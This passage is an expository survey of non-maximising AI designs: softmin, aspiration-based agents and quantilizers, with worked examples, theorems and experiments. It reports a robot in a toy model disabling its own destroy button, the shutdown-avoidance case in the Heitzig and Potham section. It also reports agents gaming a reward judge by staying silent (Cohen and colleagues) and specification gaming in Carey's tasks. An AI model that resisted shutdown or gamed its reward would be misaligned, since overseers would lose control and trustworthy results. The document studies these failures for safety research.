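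Another score measures how far the agent departs from a default policy π0, such as the habits of the warehouse drivers. The agent's probability for each action hasn't been computed yet, so Dima and colleagues use an estimate p̂, such as 1/(2 + d). With one quantity (d = 1), p̂ is 1/3. Leaving aside later steps, the score for action a is ln(p̂/π0(a)). The drivers take route B 60% of the time and route D 10%, so B scores −0.59 and D scores 1.20. Softmin on this score alone gives each action a probability proportional to π0(a)^β, so at β = 1 the agent copies the drivers. Adding a safety loss to the score at β = 1 gives softmin with π0 as the reference distribution.

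### Fourteen apples in a week

The project tests SEA and SED on a small problem. An agent must finish with fourteen apples after seven days, and it can harvest or eat up to six each day. On the first day, every action leaves fourteen within reach, so all thirteen actions have the same aspiration and the agent can choose by safety score. After harvesting *a* apples, it needs 14 − *a* from the remaining six days.

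Strictly minimising SEA or SED leads to the extreme actions that both scores were meant to prevent. On the first day, SEA is proportional to (14 − a)², which is smallest at six apples, so an agent that minimises it harvests as much as it can at the start and then stops. SED is proportional to a², which is smallest at zero, so an agent that minimises it does nothing for four days and then has to harvest at the limit.

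| Loss the agent minimises | Apples harvested on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| SEA | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| SED | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| (14 − a)² + a², updated daily | 6, 4, 2, 1, then one more on a later day |
| SEA + SED as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, then 4 and 5 in either order |

The project also tries adding the two scores together. For the first day it uses (14 − a)² + a², which is 100 for six apples and 106 for five, so argmin still harvests six. This sum omits the scaling in the definitions, where SEA is ((14 − a)/36)² and SED is (a/6)². With that scaling, the a² term has 36 times as much weight as the other term on the first day, and the agent never harvests more than five apples in a day. The project attributes the failures mainly to scores that look only one step ahead. The last row of the table suggests that the weights matter just as much, and a designer would not normally know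 the right weights in advance.

Softmin makes the choice less sensitive to such mistakes. If the score is (14 − a)² + a² for every integer a from −6 to 6, the best action, harvesting six apples, scores 100, and the worst, eating six, scores 436. Setting β to ln(100)/336, or about 0.0137, makes the best action 100 times as likely as the worst. Choosing β through these odds is the project's suggestion for when the right temperature is unclear. The weights then add up to 4.98, and the agent harvests six apples 20% of the time, five 18% and four 16%. Both candidates come from this distribution, so the coin toss between them doesn't change these probabilities.

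If harvesting six apples in a day damages the tree but the score doesn't account for this, argmin does the damage every time on day one. Softmin does it 20% of the time, which is still more than the 8% from a uniform draw because the flawed score favours that action. Softmin also worsens the average score, from 100 to 138, and about one time in twelve the agent starts the week by eating apples it is supposed to bring home. It can make up for them later, since even after eating six it needs only twenty apples over the remaining six days.

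### Combining several scores

Adding up scores lets a good result on one make up for any result on another. The project offers an alternative from economics, where production functions with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) describe how far one input can replace another. If every score Li runs from 0 to 1 and the weights bi add up to 1, the combined loss is

L = 1 − (Σ bi (1 − Li)^ρ)^(1/ρ).

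At ρ = 1 this is the ordinary weighted sum. As ρ falls, good results on other scores make up less for a bad one, and in the limit as ρ approaches −∞, the loss equals the worst single score.

Suppose one action scores 0.1 and 0.9 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0.5 and 0.55. The weighted sums are 0.5 and 0.525, so softmin at β = 10 slightly favours the lopsided action, by 1.3 to 1. At ρ = −1 the combined losses are 0.82 and 0.53, and softmin favours the balanced action by about 19 to 1. Changing ρ reverses the order of the two actions, which changing β cannot do.

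Another option is for the agent to filter first, keeping only the actions that do well on one score, for example those in the best tenth of the range between the lowest and highest loss. It repeats this for every other score except the last, to which it applies softmin. An action that fails a filter has probability zero, however well it does on the other scores. The randomness therefore protects against errors in the last score but not against errors in the filters, which can rule out every moderate action.

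In the apple problem, filtering by SEA on the first day leaves only five and six apples, and softmin on SED then selects between them. If the filter uses SED instead, it leaves −1, 0 and 1, which are all forms of procrastination, so softmin on SEA can only select among those. The order of the two scores therefore largely determines the outcome before softmin is applied.

The project describes non-maximising design as possibly necessary for safety, but not as a complete plan. An agent's aspiration could conflict with other people's goals, and using softmin to choose among ways of meeting it would not remove the conflict.

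### What the group has tested

The group has published little evidence on whether the randomness makes agents safer. The experiments by Dima and colleagues measured how much computation the algorithm needs. They generated random decision problems with ten steps, two actions per step and two possible results per action. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, and counted how many policies the algorithm had to try before it found a suitable set of reference policies. With d quantities, the average was below 2d + 1. This suggests the method can handle goals with several parts, but no simulation gave the agent a flawed safety score or compared softmin with argmin.

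*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* reports earlier work from a two-month internship, supervised by Heitzig, that adapted two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and its neural-network version DQN, to agents that aim for a given expected gain. The preliminary results were promising in multi-armed bandits, which are problems with a single repeated choice, and weaker elsewhere. They concern whether an agent can learn to hit its target, not whether choosing randomly among adequate actions prevents harm. Heitzig later turned to planning with a known world model because the difficulties came more from the learning algorithms than from the aspiration-based policies he wanted to study.

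A later line of work drops the aspirations and keeps the softness. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design a robot that tries to increase people's power, meaning roughly how many different goals they are able to reach. A person who can reach any of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power. The robot doesn't try to find out which goals people actually have. Its action values Q are always negative, and it draws action a with probability proportional to

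(−Q(a))^(−β).

This is softmin with ln(−Q) as the loss, so the odds depend on ratios between values instead of differences. Unlike in ordinary softmin, multiplying every value by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged. At β = 5, an action is 32 times less likely than another if its −Q is twice as large, and about 1.6 times less likely if its −Q is 10% larger.

Heitzig and Potham give two reasons for keeping β finite. First, it lets the robot explore, which may improve its world model. Second, if the metric misses some subtle but important aspect of power, full maximisation might drive that aspect to a very undesirable state. A finite β should help to avoid these remaining safety risks.

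They tested the robot in a small grid where a locked door stood between a person and a goal the robot did not know. During training, β rose from 1 to 5. In all five runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. So a soft maximiser at β = 5 can still carry out a simple sequence of useful actions. The experiment had no argmin robot for comparison and no deliberate error in the metric, so it does not show whether the softness made the robot safer.

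Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised metric from axioms and write the policy in the usual Boltzmann form, with probability proportional to 2^(βQ) and Q measured in bits. They describe β as a trade-off between two risks. If β is too low, the robot will too often take actions that are disempowering according to the metric. If it is too high, the robot will too reliably take actions that only seem empowering, because the world model is wrong or the metric omits something. They explain the purpose of the randomness more clearly than in the earlier work, but they give no method for finding the right β.

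Softness would also do little to prevent some of the behaviour found in the 2026 analysis. In a toy model where the robot can disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it, the robot will disable the destroy button for most parameter settings, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. Suppose disabling the button scores one bit higher than leaving it alone. At β = 5 the robot is then 32 times as likely to disable it as to leave it alone, and does so 97% of the time. With only two actions to choose from, the one the designers would object to isn't rare, so the argument that a random action is unlikely to be harmful no longer applies. At β = 1 the robot would still disable the button two times out of three, and in any other decision it would be half as likely to take an action scoring one bit below the best as to take the best one. Heitzig and Potham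 leave empirical tests of the approach to a companion paper and call for independent researchers to look for ways it could fail.

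## The view that randomness needs a trusted starting distribution

The case for random choice depends on harmful actions being rare in the distribution the agent draws from. A car that picks its steering angle uniformly at random will soon leave the road, while one that picks from the angles careful drivers have used at the same bend will probably stay on it. Plain softmin starts from a uniform distribution over the listed actions, which nobody chose for its safety, and then shifts probability towards actions with low scores.

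### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) gives the best-known version of this view. Taylor's quantilizer picks an action at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a reference distribution π0. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the work in *New paper* (2015), which suggests weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them. In one of its examples, an agent told to cure cancer could cut cancer rates by giving people some other fatal disease, but people would hardly ever do that, so a quantilizer is unlikely to do it either.

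A quantilizer ranks the actions from lowest loss to highest and keeps them in that order until their total probability under the reference distribution π0 reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, it keeps only enough of that action's probability to reach q. It discards the rest and divides the remaining probabilities by q. At q = 1 the agent copies π0. As q approaches 0 it becomes argmin over the actions with nonzero probability under π0.

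Dividing by q makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so p(a) ≤ π0(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, meaning harm that the loss score leaves out. If c is never negative, multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

Σ p(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π0(a)c(a).

A 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is therefore at most ten times that of its reference distribution, however poorly the score reflects the harm. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know c.

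Taylor also proves that no other policy with the same guarantee has a lower expected loss. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as π0 does, it violates the guarantee when that action has a hidden cost of 1 and every other action has none. So a policy that satisfies the guarantee for every possible hidden cost must keep p(a) ≤ π0(a)/q for every action. A policy minimises expected loss under that limit by giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as the limit allows, which is what a quantilizer does.

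An old worry about satisficing agents is that they might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to pass their threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building a maximiser is rare under π0. Dima and colleagues class both quantilizers and their own aspiration-based agents as non-maximising designs, though they consider goals based on a single number too restrictive for many uses.

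### Softmin with the same reference

The corresponding softmin rule is p(a) = π0(a)exp(−βL(a))/Z, where Z = Σ π0(b)exp(−βL(b)). Compared with the reference, it multiplies the probability of action a by exp(−βL(a))/Z. The numerator is at most exp(−βLmin). Z is an average of exp(−βL) under π0, so it is at least exp(−βLmax). The multiplier is therefore at most

exp(β(Lmax − Lmin)).

This limits expected hidden cost just as 1/q does. If the scores run from 0 to 1, then β = ln 10, about 2.3, guarantees a factor of at most ten whatever the reference is. The exact largest factor is exp(−βLmin)/Z, which is often much smaller than the bound.

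Suppose the warehouse drivers' records contain four kinds of route. On one trip in 10,000, a driver takes a shortcut across a floor where people are packing boxes. The scoring program's map doesn't show the packers, so the shortcut gets the best score.

| Kind of route | Loss | Drivers (π0) | 0.1-quantilizer | Softmin, β = 4.7 | Softmin, β = 18.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 3.6% |
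| Careful | 0.2 | 9.99% | 99.9% | 39.4% | 94.0% |
| Usual | 0.5 | 60% | 0 | 57.8% | 2.4% |
| Clumsy | 1 | 30% | 0 | 2.8% | 0.0001% |
| Expected loss | | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Largest factor | | 1 | 10 | 10 | 358 |

At β = 4.7, softmin has the same largest factor as the quantilizer but twice the expected loss. At β = 18.2, it has the same expected loss as the quantilizer but takes the shortcut 36 times as often. If each use of the shortcut does hidden damage of 1,000 on the scale of the scores, the expected damage per trip is 0.1 for the drivers, 1 for the quantilizer and 36 for softmin at β = 18.2. Argmin always takes the shortcut, so its expected damage is 1,000.

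Softmin is optimal by a different measure, having the lowest expected loss among policies with a given KL divergence from π0. At β = 18.2 its KL divergence from the drivers is 2.24, slightly less than the quantilizer's 2.30. But KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor over the actions the agent takes. A rare action can therefore have a very large factor while adding little to the divergence, whereas a quantilizer limits the factor for every action.

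The two rules also differ in how they respond to an extremely good score. Once an action is in the top 10% of the reference, a better score doesn't make a 0.1-quantilizer more likely to choose it. If an error in the scoring program lowers the shortcut's loss from 0 to −1, the quantilizer still takes it on 0.1% of trips, while softmin at β = 4.7 takes it on 10%. If the loss falls to −2, softmin takes it on 92%. If the scores have no lower limit, the exponential bound is infinite, which matters most when errors in the score have heavy tails.

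On the other hand, the quantilizer gives the usual routes no probability, although drivers take them on most trips. If the scoring program has wrongly marked those routes down and they are the safest, the quantilizer will never use them, whereas softmin at β = 4.7 still uses them more often than any others.

### Why the list of actions matters

The uniform distribution depends on how a programmer divides up the possible actions. In the first warehouse example, with routes A to D, a robot using plain softmin at β = 2 takes the dangerous route D on 6% of trips. If the program lists route D once for each of ten nearly identical speeds, the robot takes it on 38% of trips, whereas with argmin it would still always take route A.

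Economists know this as the red bus/blue bus problem. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* describes a commuter choosing between a car and a bus that take equally long, and softmax gives each a probability of 1/2. If the model lists red and blue buses as separate options, the car's probability falls to 1/3, although the journey has not changed. The fall is a mistake only if the two buses offer the same thing. Betancourt (2026), in *Discrete Choice Modeling*, notes that it would be reasonable if the second bus shortened the wait or added seats.

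Because softmax keeps the odds between existing options fixed, adding a new option reduces each one's probability by the same proportion. *Chapter 8 Nested Logit Model* gives a more practical case, in which planners expect a new light rail line to draw most of its riders from buses and carpools, its closest substitutes. Softmax doesn't predict this.

Pitis gives a version for language models in which a model chooses among eleven answers of equal value. Ten are paraphrases of one another and one has a different meaning. Softmax gives the ten paraphrases together 91% of the probability. If they describe a harmful plan and the score doesn't reflect the harm, the model will usually choose that plan just because there are more ways to word it.

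The standard repair is nested logit, which Pitis credits to the economist Daniel McFadden. The designer sorts similar actions into groups called nests, and the agent picks a nest before picking an action inside it. With losses in place of values, the rule inside nest k is softmin with its own inverse temperature βk. The probability of choosing nest k is proportional to exp(μSk), where

Sk = (1/βk) · ln Σ exp(−βk L(a)),

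the sum runs over the actions in the nest, and μ sets how sharply the agent chooses between nests.

Suppose the ten paraphrases among the eleven answers are in one nest and the other answer is in a second, with the same β in both nests and every loss equal to 0. The paraphrases' nest then gets a weight of 10^(μ/β), against 1 for the other. At μ = β this is ordinary softmin, and the paraphrases get 91% of the probability. They get 76% at μ = β/2 and 56% at μ = β/10. The split approaches equality only as μ/β goes to zero. Lowering μ achieves this but makes the choice between nests ignore the scores. Raising β instead lets the scores still affect that choice, but brings back hard optimisation inside each nest.

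A reference distribution can also keep duplicate actions from gaining extra probability. If it gives the distinct answer a probability of 1/2 and each paraphrase 1/20, softmin gives each meaning a probability of 1/2 when the scores are equal, and still responds to the scores when they differ. If drivers take route D on 10% of trips, dividing that 10% among ten speeds leaves the robot's total probability for D unchanged. Either way, someone has to decide which actions count as the same.

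The difficulty is plainer with continuous actions, because there is no single uniform distribution to start from. Suppose a robot can move at 1 to 10 metres per second. If its speed is drawn uniformly from that range, it exceeds 5 metres per second 56% of the time. If the time it takes to cover a metre is drawn uniformly instead, from 0.1 to 1 second, it exceeds that speed only 11% of the time. Pitis calls the choice of measure an additional modelling input, and notes that Soft Actor-Critic, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, starts from a uniform distribution in whatever coordinates its user has chosen for the actions.

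### When the reference is itself harmful or too cautious

A reference based on human behaviour will include some of the harm that people do. A quantilizer can multiply that harm by up to 1/q, and it reaches this limit when the harmful acts all score well. This is quite likely, since people often do harm by cutting corners to get a better result. In the drivers' example, the shortcut goes from one trip in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The usual reply is that the designer can choose q according to how much harm the reference does, and can first remove known harmful acts from the reference so that neither rule ever picks them.

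The guarantee also fails when the score leaves out benefits as well as harms. Suppose people take action X half the time and Y the other half, where X has a hidden benefit of 100 and Y a hidden harm of 100, so on average they do no net harm. If Y scores slightly better than X, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses Y every time and does a harm of 100. MIRI's list of the quantilizer's weaknesses accordingly includes reference distributions in which ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

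Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves more general results. Carey splits the true reward into a part the agent can compute and a hidden part, and assumes the demonstrations are good enough that the hidden part averages at least −k under them. If the hidden part has an upper limit but no lower one, quantilizers have the best guarantee. If it has a lower limit but no upper one, either plain optimisation or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

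Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, using 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximise that reward leaned so far that it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser on true performance in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot task, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, one of which was a pinball game, the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the theorem's rule.

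The opposite complaint is that the best action may be one that people almost never take. If it has a probability of one in a million under π0, a quantilizer will rarely choose it unless q is around one in a million, and the limit on hidden cost is then a million times the reference's. The same cap keeps both bizarre harms and unusual solutions rare. Most defenders accept this limitation in exchange for the guarantee.

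For moderate q, a rough quantilizer is easy to build. A program can draw 100 answers from a language model, keep the ten with the best scores and choose one of them at random. Training an agent to act like a quantilizer is harder. A contributor to a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls it an open problem. *Quantilization*, an entry in an online reference on AI safety, calls the idea more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

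### Long runs of decisions

A limit on each decision can become much looser over a sequence of decisions. Suppose a six-digit code on a keypad opens a door that should stay shut. An agent that follows the reference presses digits at random and enters the right code once in a million attempts on average. If the score favours the right digit at each press, an agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to every press enters the right code every time. Each press is at most ten times as likely as under the reference, but these factors multiply over six presses, so the full code is a million times as likely.

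The per-decision limit is enough if the hidden harms add up and one decision doesn't affect the next. If every trip by the robot scratches the floor a little, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected damage is at most ten times the drivers', however many trips it makes. The limit fails for the keypad because the harm comes from a combination of presses that are each harmless alone. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

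One remedy is to limit each step more tightly. Keeping the total factor below ten over 1,000 decisions requires a q of 0.9977 at each step, which discards only the worst 0.23% of the reference. For softmin with scores from 0 to 1, the exponential bound requires β = 0.0023. At these settings, each choice follows almost the same distribution as the reference, although small, steady differences can still add up over many decisions.

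The other remedy is to quantilize whole plans. A 0.1-quantilizer over complete codes enters the right one with probability at most 1 in 100,000. The agent can still act one step at a time, by drawing each step from the plans that the quantilizer kept and that begin with the steps already taken. But it has to score complete plans and know how likely each is under the reference distribution. When outcomes are uncertain, each plan must also specify what to do after every possible outcome.

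### When the reference is a learned imitation

No one can write down the probability of everything a careful person might do, so in practice the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this weakens the protection. Training makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, so the imitator gives a reasonable probability to the things people do, but it can still give some probability to things they never do. Suppose people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it once in 1,000 times. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the people.

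Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has this problem. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that has predicted people well so far, a slightly longer program can make the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, then predict behaviour that maximises reward. Both programs fit the past data equally well, so if the switch adds Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^−Δ of the shorter one's weight. An agent that starts maximising reward after that event is therefore within about Δ bits of KL divergence of the imitator over its whole lifetime, even if no person would ever behave that way.

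More data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a chat and earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and served as the agent's reference. They capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) over each 256-token chat.

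With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message usually drew an empty reply, which the judging program scored as neutral, so silence reliably earned 0.5 out of 1. The first few silences used up much of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted silence too, so staying silent added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats the agents did the same, less consistently. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the original model better than the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents 89% of the time. In longer chats with the same total budget, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often and the 20-nat agents more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence instead of the average per token.

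A KL budget of 10 nats lets an agent always behave in a way that the reference does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cutting the budget to 2.3 nats, the KL divergence of a 0.1-quantilizer, would still let the agent behave that way in 29% of conversations. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole conversations would do so in at most 0.05%. Softmin is the best way to optimise within a KL budget, but quantilizing limits this failure much better than such a budget does. Neither method can correct an imitator that gives too much probability to something people never do.

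Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator to a pessimistic one, which keeps every hypothesis that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the truth is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than real people do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people. The requests for help become rarer over time. But nobody yet knows how to build a practical approximation, and Cohen and colleagues say the approach might limit what a superhuman system could achieve.

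### Tying q to the reliability of the score

A designer rarely knows how much hidden cost the reference has, so Taylor's guarantee isn't enough to choose q. Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, proposes basing q on how reliable the score is known to be. The simplest version uses another of Taylor's results. If the score is wrong by at most k on average over the reference, then under a q-quantilizer the true expected loss is at most the expected score plus k/q. The designer picks the q that minimises this bound. For the four kinds of route, the chosen q depends on k as follows.

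| Average error k | Best q | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.00002 | 0.0001 | takes the shortcut every time |
| 0.00002 to 0.03 | 0.1 | takes careful routes on 99.9% of trips |
| 0.03 to 0.38 | 0.7 | takes usual routes on 86% of trips, careful ones on 14% |
| above 0.38 | 1 | copies the drivers |

Gillen's own version replaces the single score with a learned distribution over how good each policy might be. A test on held-out data bounds the average error of that distribution over the reference distribution. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across all value functions consistent with that bound. The result is often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the highest-scoring policies because their estimates are too uncertain.

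The method's weak point is that k is hard to measure when harm is rare and severe. If the shortcut does hidden damage of 1,000, the average error over the drivers' trips is 0.1, and the table gives q = 0.7. A designer who checks 1,000 of those trips has a 90% chance of finding no shortcut. If the score is right about all the other routes, k will then appear to be zero, and the robot will cross the packing floor every time. Allowing for errors as large as 1,000 avoids this, but after 1,000 clean trips the designer can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that k is below about 3. That sets q to 1, so the robot copies the drivers and ignores the score.

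## The view that softmax choice is rational in its own right

Aspiration-based agents and quantilizers use randomness to protect against a wrong score. Some theorists claim instead that softmax is a rational way to choose even when the scores are correct. They first have to explain why a rational agent would choose at random.

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, a random choice is worth the average value of the actions it might select. It is therefore never worth more than the best of those actions, and it is worth as much only when they are all equally good. If one action is worth 1 and another 0.9, tossing a coin between them is worth 0.95, so the agent would do better to take the first.

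Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, accepts this argument but finds two situations that it doesn't cover. In one, the agent has no more time to think, and the best option it knows of involves randomising. For example, a footballer who can't work out which way the goalkeeper will dive can get even odds by picking a side at random. In the other, the agent has limited memory. Suppose a driver will pass 35 stop signs on an empty road. Driving through a sign costs 2 on average in fines, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop at 32 signs and drive through three, at a total cost of 27.1, but the driver has to keep count. For a driver with no memory of earlier signs, always stopping costs 28.1, while driving through each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 27.4.

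Neither situation justifies softmax in particular, and neither applies to the warehouse robot, which can compare four scores at once and keep a log of its trips. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, considers several ways to justify random choice and concludes that random choice is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

### Chance and choice

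Pitis divides randomness into chance, which the environment settles (for example, whether a forklift is blocking the route), and choice, which the agent settles and can still change until it acts. Pitis argues that expected utility theory properly covers only chance, and applies the independence axiom, the source of the averaging rule, only to chance. That leaves open how much a set of options is worth to an agent that picks among them at random.

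Judging a softmax agent by its average value has the odd result that the agent can be worse off for gaining an option it could have ignored. Suppose an agent with β = 1 has a single action, worth 1, and then gains a second, worth 0. It takes the worse action 27% of the time, so its average falls from 1 to 0.73.

Pitis replaces averaging with four conditions on choice. Let q(a) be the value of action a, and let V be the worth of a menu, the set of available actions. A menu containing only action a is worth q(a).

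- **Policy independence:** the ratio p(a)/p(b) depends only on q(a) − q(b). This is a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- **Value independence:** the probability of an action depends only on how much V would fall if the menu lost that action.
- **Policy monotonicity:** an action with a higher value always has a higher probability.
- **Value monotonicity:** raising the value of an action never lowers V.

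The theorem concerns agents that follow expected utility theory for chance, plan consistently over time, and have at least three actions and a discount factor below 1. Such an agent meets all four conditions if and only if, for some β above zero, it chooses by softmax and values each menu at

V = (1/β) · ln Σ exp(βq(a)).

This is the logarithm term of the soft Bellman equation, an average value plus an entropy bonus, so the agent is a soft planner.

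### How the conditions force the formula

The first half of the proof is close to one that Luce gave in 1959. Let ψ(d) be the odds between two actions whose values differ by d. The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) · ψ(d₂).

Policy monotonicity makes ψ increasing, and the only increasing functions with this property are exponentials. So ψ(d) = exp(βd) for some positive β, which gives softmax choice.

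The second half finds the worth of a menu. By value independence, there is a function f(p) that gives the drop in V when the menu loses an action of probability p. A menu of two actions can start from either one, so q(1) + f(p₂) = q(2) + f(p₁). Softmax says how q(1) − q(2) relates to the probabilities, which gives

f(p₁) − f(p₂) = (1/β) · ln(p₁/p₂).

With three actions, adding the second and then the third must give the same total as adding the third and then the second. The function f(p) = −ln(1 − p)/β satisfies both requirements.

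To show that this solution is unique, Pitis takes any other solution and considers h, the difference between the two. If h had a positive maximum at some p, the requirements would force it to have the same value at p(1 − p), which is closer to zero. Repeating the step would give points arbitrarily close to zero where h still has that value. But h goes to zero there, so it cannot have a positive maximum. The same argument rules out a negative minimum, so h is zero everywhere. Summing f as the menu grows by one action at a time then gives the formula for V.

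### What the entropy bonus stands for

For the agent with actions worth 1 and 0, the menu is worth 1.31, of which 0.73 is the average and 0.58 is the entropy bonus. Pitis calls the bonus an option premium. It is the extra value of choosing for oneself over having a lottery with the same odds imposed. An agent that is still learning could change its mind if its estimates changed, but not if it were bound by the lottery. The premium is large when several actions are about equally good and close to zero when one is far better than the rest.

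The premium can make an agent value an option that makes it worse off. At β = 2, the robot's menu of four routes would be worth 0.28 less without route A and 0.03 less without route D, the dangerous one. If the warehouse closes route D, the robot's expected loss falls from 0.17 to 0.12, because it no longer takes that route by chance. Yet a soft planner counts the closure as a small reduction in value, as value monotonicity requires.

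It is also unclear why the premium should exist when the values are known and fixed, since the agent then has no reason to change its mind. Pitis acknowledges that the conditions don't explain why choice is valuable. The theorem assumes that it is and derives what the premium must be.

### How much the conditions assume

Much of the proof depends on value independence, which Pitis describes as a strong assumption. Either of two other assumptions could replace it. One is that a small rise in an action's value raises V in proportion to how often the agent takes that action. The other is that the bonus is a sum of separate terms, one for each action. The first half of the proof needs none of these assumptions, so a designer can accept softmax as a choice rule without accepting the entropy bonus or soft planning.

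Hard optimisation nearly passes the test. Leaving ties aside, it satisfies value independence, because an action has probability 1 if the menu would be worth less without it, and 0 otherwise. It fails policy monotonicity, because argmin gives routes C and D the same probability, zero, although C is better. But an agent that means to take neither route has no evident reason to make one more likely than the other. Policy monotonicity therefore depends on the assumption that the agent will sometimes take inferior actions, which a defender of argmin would dispute. Pitis describes the choice between soft and hard planning as a design decision about whether the agent values its own ability to choose.

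The theorem also requires at least three actions. With only two, policy independence allows many other rules, including argmax with Gaussian noise on the values. People who compare language models' answers usually see two at a time, so the theorem does not show that their judgements must follow the softmax model that developers commonly use.

The four conditions also don't determine β, and a value of β means nothing until the scale of the rewards is set. A robot with a β of one million satisfies all four conditions and in practice always chooses route A. So a designer who accepts the theorem still can't use it to decide how random an agent should be.

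The problem with duplicate actions comes from the policy independence condition. Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues (2023) derive softmax without it in *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit*. Their main condition is that combining unrelated decisions whose payoffs add up doesn't change the choice probabilities within each decision. For example, if someone answers each of two separately paid quiz questions correctly with probability 2/3 when facing it alone, they must do the same when facing both. A stronger version also requires the two answers to be independent, so that the person gets both right with probability 4/9. Under either version, adding the choice of a charging point to a model of the robot doesn't change how likely it is to take each route.

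The stronger version, together with monotonicity and continuity, allows only softmax with a value that is linear in the payoffs. The main condition also allows mixtures of softmax rules with different values of β, because it lets the two answers be correlated, as when a person is more alert on some days than others. Duplicate actions cause the same problem as before, since the formula is the same. Argmin fails only continuity, because a tiny change in two nearly equal scores can switch its choice completely. This is at least a reason against argmin that a safety engineer might care about, since real scores contain small errors.

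### Other rules for choosing at random

Pitis compares softmax with three other rules that reinforcement-learning researchers use.

| Rule | Odds between two actions ignore the rest | Better actions are always likelier | Every action is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | yes | yes | yes |
| ε-greedy | no | no | yes |
| Thompson sampling | no | not always | not always |
| Sparsemax | no | only among actions it uses | no |

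Suppose an ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 can take route A, B or C. It takes B and C on 3.3% of trips each. If A closes, B becomes the best route and the robot takes it on 95% of trips, so the odds of B over C go from even to 19 to 1. Under softmin at β = 10, the odds are 55 to 1 whether A is open or not.

In Thompson sampling, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each action's value. It draws one value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw. In Pitis's counterexample, action a is worth 2 or 5 and action b is worth 0 or 4, all with even odds. Action a wins in three of the four combinations, so the agent prefers it to b by 3 to 1. Adding an action c that is certainly worth 3 lowers those odds to 2 to 1, because c wins when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, a case that a used to win.

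This is hard to call a mistake, because the agent's randomness reflects what it doesn't know, and c is the best action in exactly the case where a was only the better of two poor ones. Thompson sampling breaks policy independence for a good reason, which weakens the claim that every rational agent should obey it.

Sparsemax replaces the entropy bonus with one based on 1 − Σp², and gives poor actions a probability of exactly zero. At β = 2, a robot using it goes by A on 53% of trips, B on 43%, C on 3% and D never. If B closes, the odds of A over C fall from 16:1 to 3:1. Sparsemax looks safer than softmin when every route is open, because softmin takes D on 6% of trips at the same β, but if both A and B close, the sparsemax robot goes by D on a quarter of trips. Pitis also used 500 random sets of values to test a family of bonuses that includes entropy and the sparsemax bonus. Only entropy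 kept the odds between two fixed actions constant.

### Randomness from limited information

Economists have derived softmax from the cost of finding out which action is best. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, describe a person who doesn't know the payoffs and can pay to learn about them. The cost is λ for each unit by which the person's uncertainty falls, with uncertainty measured as entropy. One way to picture this is as a fee for each yes-or-no question. The best strategy leads the person to take action i with probability

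P⁰(i) exp(v(i)/λ) / Σ P⁰(j) exp(v(j)/λ)

where v(i) is the true payoff and P⁰(i) is how likely the person was to take action i before learning anything. The cost λ plays the role of the temperature. If the actions look alike beforehand, the P⁰ terms are all equal and cancel, leaving plain softmax.

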